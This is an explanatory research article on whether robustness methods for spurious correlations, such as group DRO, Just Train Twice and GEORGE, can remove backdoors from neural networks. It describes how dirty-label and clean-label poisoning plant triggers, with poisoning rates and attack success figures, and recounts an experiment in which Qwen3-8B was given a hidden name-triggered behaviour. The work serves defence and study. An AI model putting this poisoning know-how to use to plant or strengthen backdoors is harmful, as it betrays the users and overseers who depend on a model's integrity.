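# Using spurious-correlation robustness methods to remove backdoors from neural networks

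## Spurious correlations, backdoors and the proposal to treat them alike

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, the model outputs the label the attacker wants, called the target label. Attackers often plant a backdoor by adding training examples that carry both the trigger and the target label, so that the network learns to connect the two.

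Networks learn connections of this sort even without an attacker. A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions several examples. In ImageNet, a large image collection, most pictures labelled "butterfly" also show flowers. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays, which differed between hospitals. Researchers have developed many training methods to address this problem. Because a backdoor trigger behaves much like a spurious feature, some have proposed using the same methods against backdoors.

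### Waterbirds and the worst group

Most networks learn by empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input x with a label y, ERM looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The loss ℓ measures how badly the network does on one example, and every example counts equally. The formula does not distinguish a feature that defines the task from one that merely accompanies the label. If the accompanying feature is easier to learn, ERM tends to produce a network that relies on it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that deep networks generally tend to rely on simple patterns, such as a background, over complex ones, such as the shape of an object, even when both predict the label equally well. A simple feature that a network uses in place of the features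 that define the task is called a shortcut.

The standard test case is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Label and background together divide the images into four groups, a group being the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, list their sizes:

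| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images (95%), but wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird over land. These are the counterexample groups, where the spurious feature is present but the label it predicts is wrong.

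Real networks do better than this caricature, but they can still do badly on some groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, with ERM. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handles worst, was 60.0%. It made no mistakes on the training images in any group, so the weakness showed only on new images. When they stopped training after a single pass over the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

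The average accuracy is 93.8% even though the network is nearly always wrong on one group, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Complete failure on a group with a 1.2% share lowers the average by little more than one percentage point.

One might suspect that the rare groups simply contain harder pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues have evidence against that. They trained the same kind of network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background carries no information about the bird, and worst-group accuracy came to 91.9%. With the usual 95% correlation, their network reached 73.8%. (That is well above the 60.0% of Sagawa and colleagues, a reminder that worst-group figures for ERM depend a good deal on the details of training.)

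### How a backdoor gets into a network

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that detects US traffic signs. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training set, each with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. When Gu and colleagues put a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

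Nearly every backdoor study reports some version of these two percentages. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the attack succeeds, here 90.3%. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, here 89.3%. An attacker wants both to be high, since a user who sees poor clean accuracy will reject the model. A defender wants to lower ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

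In text, the trigger can be a rare word. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "mb". The attacker inserts it into positive film reviews such as "this movie is tasteful" and labels them negative. A classifier trained on enough of these will label any review containing "mb" as negative.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or inserted. He et al. used a rate of 20% in their experiments, which would be hard for an attacker to achieve in practice, but much lower rates can work. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), where the trigger was a whole sentence, 100 poisoned examples (a rate of 1%) gave an ASR of up to about 95% and left clean accuracy unharmed. Manoj and Blum (2021) offer a theoretical reason in *Excess Capacity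 and Backdoor Poisoning*. They proved, for a simplified setting with an ERM learner, that the attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples, and that this number can be a vanishingly small fraction of the training set if clean data is plentiful.

The traffic-sign attack and the "mb" attack both put wrong labels on the poisoned examples. Surveys such as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) call these dirty-label attacks. Their weakness is that anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" will notice the error. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so the labels are correct and a person checking them finds no errors.

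Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because a network that can classify a poisoned input from its ordinary content is likely to ignore the trigger, which does little to reduce the loss. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) therefore alters the poisoned images so that their content becomes hard to classify while a person still sees the right object. The text experiments in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) are consistent with this explanation. With the rare word "cf" as the trigger, the most efficient attack used wrong labels, while a plain clean-label attack stayed below a 60% attack success rate (ASR) at similar poisoning rates.

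ASR figures from different studies may not be comparable because the studies do not all count the same inputs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, count only triggered inputs whose true label differs from the target label. The definition in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) covers all samples that contain the trigger. If some of those samples already belong to the target class, classifying them correctly counts as a successful attack. On a balanced two-class test set, a model with no backdoor could therefore have an ASR of around 50%.

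In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the user outsources all the training to an untrustworthy contractor, who can change the training procedure as well as the data. A robust training method cannot help this user, who does none of the training. The proposal to borrow methods from spurious correlations therefore mostly concerns cases where the attacker has tampered with the data but the defender still runs the training, or at least the last part of it.

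### Why the two look alike

MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, contains a spurious correlation between negation words and contradiction. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions make up a third of the training pairs, but 76% of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word such as "never" or "nothing", according to counts by Hill and colleagues. A network can therefore classify many pairs correctly by treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction. A network can use the word "mb" in a poisoned set of film comments in the same way, but an attacker inserted that word.

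Liu and colleagues treat a backdoor as a spurious correlation, which they define as a relation between a feature and a label that holds in one setting and disappears in another. In the poisoned training data, the probability of the target label given the trigger is 1, but in deployment the trigger has no bearing on the correct label. Manoj and Blum similarly require that adding a trigger leave an input's true label unchanged, as when a yellow square is added to a stop sign.

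Average test accuracy also hides the problem in both cases, but more so for backdoors. The Waterbirds test set contains waterbirds on land, so breaking the results down by group reveals the failure. An ordinary traffic-sign test set contains no stop signs with yellow squares, so no breakdown of the results will show how the network classifies them.

Backdoors differ from spurious correlations in some ways that affect whether a method will carry over. The background in Waterbirds predicts the label imperfectly, whereas the trigger in a standard attack predicts it perfectly, so the counterexample group is empty. Waterbirds images are also labelled by the bird's species, whatever the background, so a network that learned only about birds would fit the training data, apart from some incorrect labels that Hill and colleagues note. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have incorrect labels,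 so a network that learned only about traffic signs would be marked wrong on all of them. A method that puts more emphasis on the examples a network gets wrong could therefore strengthen the backdoor.

### The proposal

Spurious-correlation robustness methods fall into five families. Group-robust training minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group instead of the average loss; the best-known version is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues. Error-based upweighting, as in *Just Train Twice* (2021), trains one model in the ordinary way and then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified. A third family deliberately trains one model to rely on the shortcut, so that a second model can learn what is left. Last-layer retraining keeps the features a network has already learned and refits only its final layer; Kirichenko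 and colleagues do this on a small dataset where all groups are equally common. Invariance objectives use data from several environments, such as different hospitals, to train a model to rely on features that predict the label in the same way in all of them.

Manoj and Blum wrote in 2021 that one can think of backdoor attacks as exploiting spurious features, but they gave the idea only a sentence in their related-work section and did not pursue it. In 2023, He et al., who call that treatment cursory, based a defence for text classifiers on this idea. Their defence looks for words and grammatical patterns that occur with one label suspiciously often and discards the training examples that contain them. It borrows a way of filtering data from research on spurious correlations, so its results provide little evidence about whether group-robust training or any of the other four families would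 remove a backdoor.

Two years later, Liu and colleagues found in their survey of distribution shift and AI safety that research on backdoors and research on spurious correlations remained largely separate, with only a few studies exploring the connection. They cite three, including the work of He and colleagues. They also suggest that each area could use the other's methods, and that methods for learning invariant features or separating spurious features from genuine ones might help against varied, hard-to-see triggers.

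That suggestion rests on a match between definitions, which does not show that the methods will work. Each of the five families was built for data like Waterbirds and needs something such data can supply: a group label on every training image, a small balanced dataset, a supply of correctly labelled counterexamples, or several environments in which the correlation varies. A defender facing a backdoor may have none of these. Group labels, for example, would have to mark which examples contain the trigger, and the defender usually does not know what the trigger is. The question is therefore which methods transfer to backdoors, under what conditions, and how much knowledge of the trigger each requires.

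## Group-robust training when the trigger is known

Defenders rarely have trigger labels, which mark the images that contain the trigger. Assuming they do is still useful, because if the method fails even with perfect trigger labels, it has a problem besides missing labels.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces ERM's average loss with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

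minimize over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. Larger groups get no extra weight, so on Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

Training could simply pick out the worst group at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that sort unstable. Theirs gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts the weights and the network in turn:

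1. Draw a group g at random, and then an example from that group.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on the example and multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small constant.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change θ to reduce the loss on the example, with a step proportional to q_g.

If a group's loss stays above the others, its share of the weight keeps growing, and its examples change the network more with each update. The goal is still to minimize the largest group loss, because a weighted average of the group losses is highest when all the weight is on the group with the largest loss.

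This does little for a network that memorizes its training data, as the ERM network on Waterbirds did. When the loss is close to zero on every training group, there is no worst group left to improve. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization, meaning some restriction that stops the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried early stopping and a much larger ℓ2 penalty, which is a cost on large parameter values. These are their worst-group test accuracies on Waterbirds:

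| Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty 10,000 times larger | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass over the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings from a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

With standard regularization, group DRO still helped somewhat on Waterbirds, but both methods scored 41.1% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious feature.

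Strong regularization makes ERM worse because the network can no longer fit every training image, and misclassifying the rare group raises the average loss only a little. Under the large penalty, ERM got only 35.7% of the *training* images right in its worst group, while group DRO got 97.5%. Group DRO cannot lower its loss by misclassifying the rare group, so its average accuracy is lower (93.5% against 97.0% in the wider search).

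Accuracy also drops the most between training and test for the smallest groups. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With the large ℓ2 penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### Why the shortcut loses on Waterbirds

The background-only classifier described earlier has an average error of 5% on the training images and a worst-group error of 100%. A classifier that used only the bird would make no errors. Switching to the bird-only classifier would therefore lower the ERM objective by 5 percentage points and the group DRO objective by 100.

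That margin exists only because the training set contains waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, generalize this requirement using an ideal dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature value is equally common. Group DRO has a good chance of succeeding if some mixture of the training groups reproduces that ideal. Waterbirds meets this condition, because weighting its four groups equally makes the background useless for predicting the bird.

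The spurious feature can also be a distinct object rather than a diffuse background. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) describes medical images in which a visible device was correlated with disease. An ERM classifier relied on the device, while a classifier trained with DRO learned to ignore it and did better on the minority subgroups. A device in a scan is not so different from a yellow square on a stop sign, so a trigger's appearance does not rule out group DRO, but forming the groups it requires is an obstacle.

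### The groups of a poisoned dataset

Take a training set of 50,000 images in ten classes, 5,000 per class. An attacker picks 500 images from classes 1 to 9, stamps the trigger on them and changes their labels to class 0. Ten labels, with and without the trigger, make twenty possible groups:

| Group | Images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger, labelled class 0 | 5,000 | 10.0% |
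| No trigger, labelled class 1 to 9 (nine groups) | 44,500 | 89.0% |
| Trigger, labelled class 0 (all wrongly) | 500 | 1.0% |
| Trigger, labelled class 1 to 9 (nine groups) | 0 | 0.0% |

The last row is the counterexample group, or strictly nine of them, and it is empty.

The effect of this on group DRO is derived here from the objective, not measured in experiments. The derivation again compares two idealized networks. One classifies every image by its content and ignores the trigger, which is what the defender wants. The other outputs class 0 whenever it detects the trigger and otherwise classifies by content.

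| Dataset and network | Average training error | Worst-group training error |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background only | 5.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds, bird only | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned set, content only | 1.0% | 100% |
| Poisoned set, trigger first, then content | 0% | 0% |

On the poisoned set, a network without the backdoor has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it disagrees with the wrong labels on all 500 triggered images. ERM already favours the backdoored network by one percentage point of average accuracy, and group DRO favours it by 100 points of worst-group accuracy.

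Other group weights do not help the defender unless the triggered group's weight is zero, which amounts to deleting the group. If the triggered group has weight q, the content-only network has a weighted error of q and the backdoored network has a weighted error of zero. Giving the eleven non-empty groups equal weight, a common and simpler alternative to group DRO, increases the backdoored network's advantage by raising the triggered group's share from 1% to 9.1%.

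The condition from Zhou and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) represents the training data as a mixture of group distributions, each with its own proportion. Group DRO changes the proportions but not the groups' contents, so if the training set has no triggered picture of a cat labelled "cat", no choice of proportions will produce one.

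The refinements that help on Waterbirds now help the attacker. A strongly regularized ERM network might fail to fit the 500 triggered images, as it failed to fit the waterbirds on land, although a trigger is usually easy to learn. Group DRO prevents this failure. The C/√n_g term favours the backdoor further, because it is about 3.2 times as large for the 500 triggered images as for the 5,000 clean images of class 0. Once the network has learned the trigger, any drift away from it raises the triggered group's loss and therefore the group's weight.

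Tuning can also favour models that keep the backdoor. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, trained over 5,000 models and found that a poor choice of settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%. Practitioners therefore choose the settings that give the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. If the defender takes that set from the poisoned data, its triggered images are also labelled class 0, so tuning will select against models without the backdoor.

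It is harder to say how much group DRO would worsen a real backdoor. In many dirty-label attacks, ERM already learns the trigger almost completely, so group DRO can't raise the ASR much further. It should raise the ASR most when there are too few poisoned examples for ERM to learn the trigger.

### A federated experiment with a malicious worker

A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that gave group DRO the true trigger labels. The closest work is *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which ran group DRO on groups inferred from the data by clustering.

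*Federated Distributionally Robust Optimization with Non-Convex Objectives* (Jiao, Yang and Song, 2023) offers a different kind of evidence, from federated learning. In federated learning, several devices or organizations, called workers, train a shared model through a central server without sharing their data. A distributionally robust version minimizes the loss under the worst weighting of the workers, so it is group DRO with workers as the groups.

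Jiao and colleagues made one worker malicious. It stamped a trigger on a small part of its data and changed those labels to the target label, and it could also inflate its training loss to mislead the server. They used three datasets of motion-sensor recordings, with 6, 5 and 15 workers, and a three-class subset of Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, with 3 workers. They then measured the ASR under several training methods:

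| Method | SHL (6 workers) | Person Activity (5) | Chest accelerometer (15) | Fashion MNIST (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38.2% | 33.3% | 55.4% | 82.0% |
| AFL | 68.6% | 43.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% |
| DRFA-Prox | 21.2% | 27.3% | 30.8% | 63.2% |
| ASPIRE-EASE | 9.2% | 22.4% | 14.5% | 45.1% |

FedAvg weights all workers equally. AFL (agnostic federated learning) trains against the worst-case weighting, which makes it the closest of these methods to group DRO. Its ASR was 8 to 30 points higher than FedAvg's on every dataset. Jiao and colleagues explain that AFL can assign more weight to the malicious worker. AFL gives more weight to workers with high loss, whether the loss is high because training has neglected them or because they are malicious. Without an attack, the same mechanism raised accuracy on the worst-off worker from 66.6% to 77.3% on Fashion MNIST.

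DRFA-Prox and ASPIRE-EASE (the method Jiao and colleagues propose) also look for a bad weighting, but keep it close to a prior, a set of weights chosen in advance. Both had a lower ASR than FedAvg. Jiao and colleagues say this is because the prior led to lower weights for malicious workers. That is plausible only if the prior was informative. Under a uniform prior, a worker with an unusually high loss should get at least an equal share of the weight, so the ASR should be no lower than with FedAvg. The lower ASR therefore seems to come more from knowing in advance which workers to distrust than from worst-case training.

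The experiment confirms that extra weight on a poisoned group strengthens the backdoor, which is the most important step in the derivation. It does not settle the case of trigger groups, because the malicious worker's group mixed poisoned and clean data, and the worker could inflate its loss on purpose, which an attacker who only poisons a dataset cannot do.

### Delete, relabel or add counterexamples

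A defender who has trigger labels can change the contents of the groups instead of their weights. There are three ways to do so.

The simplest method is to delete the 500 triggered images and train on the remaining 49,500 with ordinary ERM. None of the remaining images contains the trigger, so the network cannot learn to connect it with class 0.

Correcting the labels keeps the 500 images but takes more information. A trigger label shows that an image's class label is suspect but doesn't give the correct class, so a person or a clean model has to supply it. *DataElixir* (2023) trains a model on data it has already purified, then uses that model to label the suspicious remainder. Relabelling also has a small side effect in this example, where all 500 images come from classes 1 to 9. After correction, the trigger becomes a sign that an image is *not* class 0. Stamping the trigger on some real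 class 0 images would fix that.

The third option is to add triggered images with correct labels, which fills the empty groups. The defender must be able to reproduce the trigger, not just recognize it. This also seems to be the only option where group DRO is useful, but the result is disappointing if the poisoned images stay in the training set.

Suppose the defender stamps the trigger on 4,500 clean images, 500 from each of the nine other classes, and adds them with their correct labels. Suppose also that the network is regularized strongly enough that it cannot memorize which individual images are poisoned. For a triggered cat, the training data now give conflicting answers, "class 0" and "cat". Let p be the probability the network gives to class 0 and 1 − p the probability it gives to the correct class. With the usual logarithmic loss:

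- the loss on the poisoned group is −ln p;
- the loss on each counterexample group is −ln(1 − p).

ERM weights every image equally, so with 500 poisoned images and 4,500 correctly labeled triggered ones, the average loss is lowest when the attacker's label has probability p = 500/5,000 = 10%. The network therefore classifies triggered images correctly. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two groups' losses, which is lowest where they are equal, at p = 50%. More counterexamples would lower p under ERM but leave it at 50% under group DRO, because group size does not enter the objective. In this derived, idealized case, ordinary training would remove the backdoor, while group DRO would give the attacker's label and the correct label equal probability on every triggered input.

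Waterbirds has no such conflict between groups. A dirty-label attack therefore creates two problems, an empty counterexample group and wrong labels. Adding images does not remove the wrong labels.

Deleting the poisoned images means that counterexamples don't have to outweigh them, but counterexamples are still useful in two cases, neither of which needs group DRO. First, the trigger labels may be incomplete. If they miss 50 of the 500 poisoned images, deletion leaves those 50 in place, and they may be enough for a backdoor. Adding the 4,500 stamped images as well would reduce p to about 1% under ERM. Second, counterexamples help someone who has received a trained model and does not want to retrain it from scratch. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a defence called Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs an approximate trigger, adds it to clean images and continues training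 the model on them with their correct labels.

### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

The added images must contain the trigger. More clean data without it can make the problem worse, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed with handwritten digits in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained a small network on correctly labelled digits, then continued training it on 500 poisoned images and 2,000 clean ones. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The clean images showed 5, 6, 8 and 9 with correct labels and no patch. When they tested the network on images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned, with the patch added, it classified 9.8% of them as 7.

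Then they added 9,000 clean (unpatched and correctly labeled) images of the digits 0 to 4. The share rose to 60.5%, while the network classified at most 0.3% of unpatched digits as 7. When they instead added 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the share fell to 6.2%, so the amount of data does not explain the rise.

A group table makes sense of this. In the original mix, every digit from 0 to 4 has the patch and the label 7, so the network can attribute the label to the patch or to the shape of the digit. The 9,000 clean images fill the group that was missing, digits 0 to 4 *without* the patch, and rule out the shape. Only the patch remains. (Patched digits from 0 to 4 almost always came out as 7 either way. The clean data made the backdoor spread to other digits.)

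Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user named Michael. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 similar lists from an ordinary copy, written for other users or for no named user, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Replacing the added lists with general instruction data brought the rate back to 0%.

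They explain the effect with a simple regression model, in which the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Since a name is a small part of a prompt, c is much larger than a. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean lists gives L ≈ 76%. They chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72% does not test the model. The model also does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

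In the 50,000-image example, the clean groups are already full, so the data already contains the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add. Their result counts against diluting a suspect dataset with more clean data of the same kind. It also counts against testing a suspect batch by training on it alone, because a batch that looks harmless that way can still create a backdoor when mixed with other data. It does not count against deleting poisoned examples, since clean data cannot strengthen a backdoor once those examples are gone.

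### Clean-label poisoning and existing counterexamples

The derivation so far relied on wrong labels, but a clean-label attack doesn't use any. Suppose the attacker stamps the trigger on 500 of the 5,000 class 0 images and doesn't change their labels. The groups are then 500 triggered images of class 0, 4,500 clean images of class 0, and 45,000 clean images of the other classes. As before, there are no triggered images of the other classes.

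The content-only network and the backdoored network now both get everything right, so both have zero worst-group error and group DRO does not favour either. Training produces whichever is easier to learn. The label-consistent attack described earlier exploits this by making the content of the stamped images hard to classify. That raises the triggered group's loss for any network that ignores the trigger, and group DRO then gives the group more weight, which favours the backdoored network.

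In the clean-label case, deleting the triggered images still works, but it removes 10% of class 0. Relabelling does nothing, as the labels are already correct. Adding triggered images of the other classes, with their correct labels, works much better than in the dirty-label case, because no two groups conflict and a network that classifies by content can classify every group correctly. Waterbirds has the same group structure, and this is the only poisoned case where group DRO should work as designed.

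Some datasets already contain correctly labelled triggered images, without the defender adding them. The trigger may be an ordinary object that also appears in clean photographs, or the attacker may have included triggered images with correct labels. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) describes attacks that do this, which weakens the link between trigger and target label and makes the poisoned images harder to detect. If the remaining poisoned images have wrong labels, the conflict between groups returns, and group DRO treats the poisoned group the same as the correctly labelled ones. If all labels are correct, group DRO can use even a few counterexamples that would have little effect under ERM.

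In that favourable case, the trigger labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without the gender labels, using "wearing lipstick" as a stand-in and adding four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. A rough idea of the trigger might be enough, provided that counterexamples exist.

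Their number still matters. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that a very small group does not cover the variety of images it stands for, however much weight it gets. Joshi and colleagues found that every method they tested, including group DRO, struggled as the number of groups or classes grew, and their largest dataset had 16 groups, compared with 20 here. A defender who can reproduce the trigger can avoid small groups by stamping it on as many images of each class as needed. But once the trigger appears equally often in every class, it no longer predicts the label, and ERM does not encourage the network to rely on it any more than group DRO does.

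## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Error-based methods use the mistakes of a first model as a rough substitute for these labels. This works well on Waterbirds, but on a poisoned dataset it can strengthen the backdoor.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) is the simplest method of this kind:

1. Train a network with ERM, but regularize it and stop early so that it cannot fit the whole training set.
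2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. They form the error set E.
3. Make a new training set with λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on the new set with ERM. This is the final model.

The early stop matters because a network that fits every training example leaves E empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was highest when training of the first network stopped after 40 to 60 epochs (passes over the data).

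*Just Train Twice* (JTT) reports worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO, which trains with the true group labels. On CelebA, JTT reached 81.1%, ERM 47.2% and group DRO 88.9%. JTT uses no group labels on the training set, although it needs some on a validation set for tuning.

The paper's statistics on the error set give approximate counts for Waterbirds. The last column shows how many images of each group the second network trains on when λ is 100:

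| Group | Training images | In E | After upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

In the original data, 85% of the birds over water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of the birds over land. After upweighting, the shares are 67% and 56%, so the background is a weak predictor of the type of bird.

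More than half of E consists of waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. *Just Train Twice* suggests that these images end up in E because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing them from E lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. The individual images in E hardly matter, since replacing each one with a random image from the same group gave 86%. JTT therefore works by changing the proportions of the groups, much as group DRO does, and it does not check whether the examples in E are labeled correctly.

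### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, try to recover the groups themselves. Their method, GEORGE, has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Within each class, cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, meaning the activations just before its final layer. The algorithm chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are, and then splits them further to find small ones.
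3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

They argue that a group with a high error rate should be at least partly separable in this way. If two groups within a class had the same representations, the network would perform equally well on both. A group on which it does worse must therefore lie further over the boundary between the classes.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.3% to 76.2%. Its clusters were heavily mixed. The cluster that best matched waterbirds on land contained 91% of those images, but they made up only 19% of the cluster. On CelebA, GEORGE reached 53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO with the true groups. GEORGE reached 87.3% when it instead clustered the representations of a large, general-purpose image network.

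Another dataset used to test GEORGE contains photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the benign ones show a brightly coloured patch. GEORGE separated the benign images with a patch from those without one almost perfectly. A patch is also a common backdoor trigger, so a method like this might well find the triggered images. It would then try to improve the model's accuracy on that group.

### Why poisoned examples look like a minority group

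JTT and GEORGE are both based on the premise that the examples ERM handles badly are legitimate members of a rare group. Sohoni and colleagues come close to stating this when they assume that the hidden subclasses are "meaningful" rather than arbitrary sets of examples.

A dirty-label attack violates this premise. In the 50,000-image example from the previous section, a first network that classified every image by its content would misclassify exactly the 500 poisoned images, so these would make up E. With λ = 50, their share of the training set would rise from 1% to 34%.

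If the first network has learned the trigger, it gives the poisoned images the attacker's label, so they stay out of E. JTT then keeps them in the training data without upweighting them. A standard attack provides no triggered images with correct labels that JTT could upweight instead. If the data did contain such counterexamples, a first network that had learned the trigger would misclassify them as the target label. JTT would then upweight them, as it does waterbirds on land, and should work as designed.

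### Backdoors under JTT and GEORGE

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested both methods on poisoned versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. They used a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which started from features learned on ImageNet, and they averaged each result over three runs. They tried three attacks:

- The backdoor attack poisons 1% of the training set. The trigger is a white square of 25 by 25 pixels near the bottom right corner. On Waterbirds, the poisons are landbirds on land with the label "waterbird". On CelebA, they are men without blond hair with the label "blond".
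- The label-flipping attack poisons 2%. It also puts wrong labels on images from a large group, but it has no trigger. Its aim is to make the model worse on that group, so its "success rate" is the relative drop in accuracy there.
- Gradient matching poisons 1% and keeps the labels correct. It makes small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies five particular test images. It has no trigger either.

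For the backdoor, ASR counts test images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger but incorrectly with it. "Selected" below means in JTT's error set or GEORGE's smallest cluster. The smallest legitimate group is waterbirds on land or blond men.

| Method, dataset, attack | Poisons selected | Smallest legitimate group selected | ASR | ASR without extra weight on poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
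| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | 15.8% | 0.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, label flipping | 98.2% | 94.6% | 31.4% | 0.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 100.0% | 96.2% | 20.0% | 13.3% |

In every case, the method selected a larger share of the poisons than of the group it was supposed to help. A poisoned landbird on land has the same background and the same label as a real waterbird on land, and a network that relies on the background gets both wrong. GEORGE put both into one cluster, and letting it choose the number of clusters automatically did not separate them. (A cleaner cluster would not have helped. Group DRO on a group made up only of poisons favours the backdoor, as the previous section showed.)

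Judging by the selection rates, JTT's error set on Waterbirds held about 390 images, about 46 of them poisons. Upweighting the error set with λ = 100 raises the poisons' share of the training set from 1% to about 11%.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 79.3% with the backdoor at full strength and 79.2% when the poisons got no extra weight, so a defender who checked only accuracy could easily miss the backdoor.

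### The effect of the extra weight

For the last column of the table, which they call the ideal case, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues removed the poisons from the upweighted set by hand. The poisons stayed in the training set at normal weight, so the low ASR means that the triggered images needed extra weight to plant a backdoor under these training settings. When they instead forced every poison into the upweighted set, ASR hardly changed (20.9% on Waterbirds and 97.7% on CelebA), because JTT had already selected nearly all of them.

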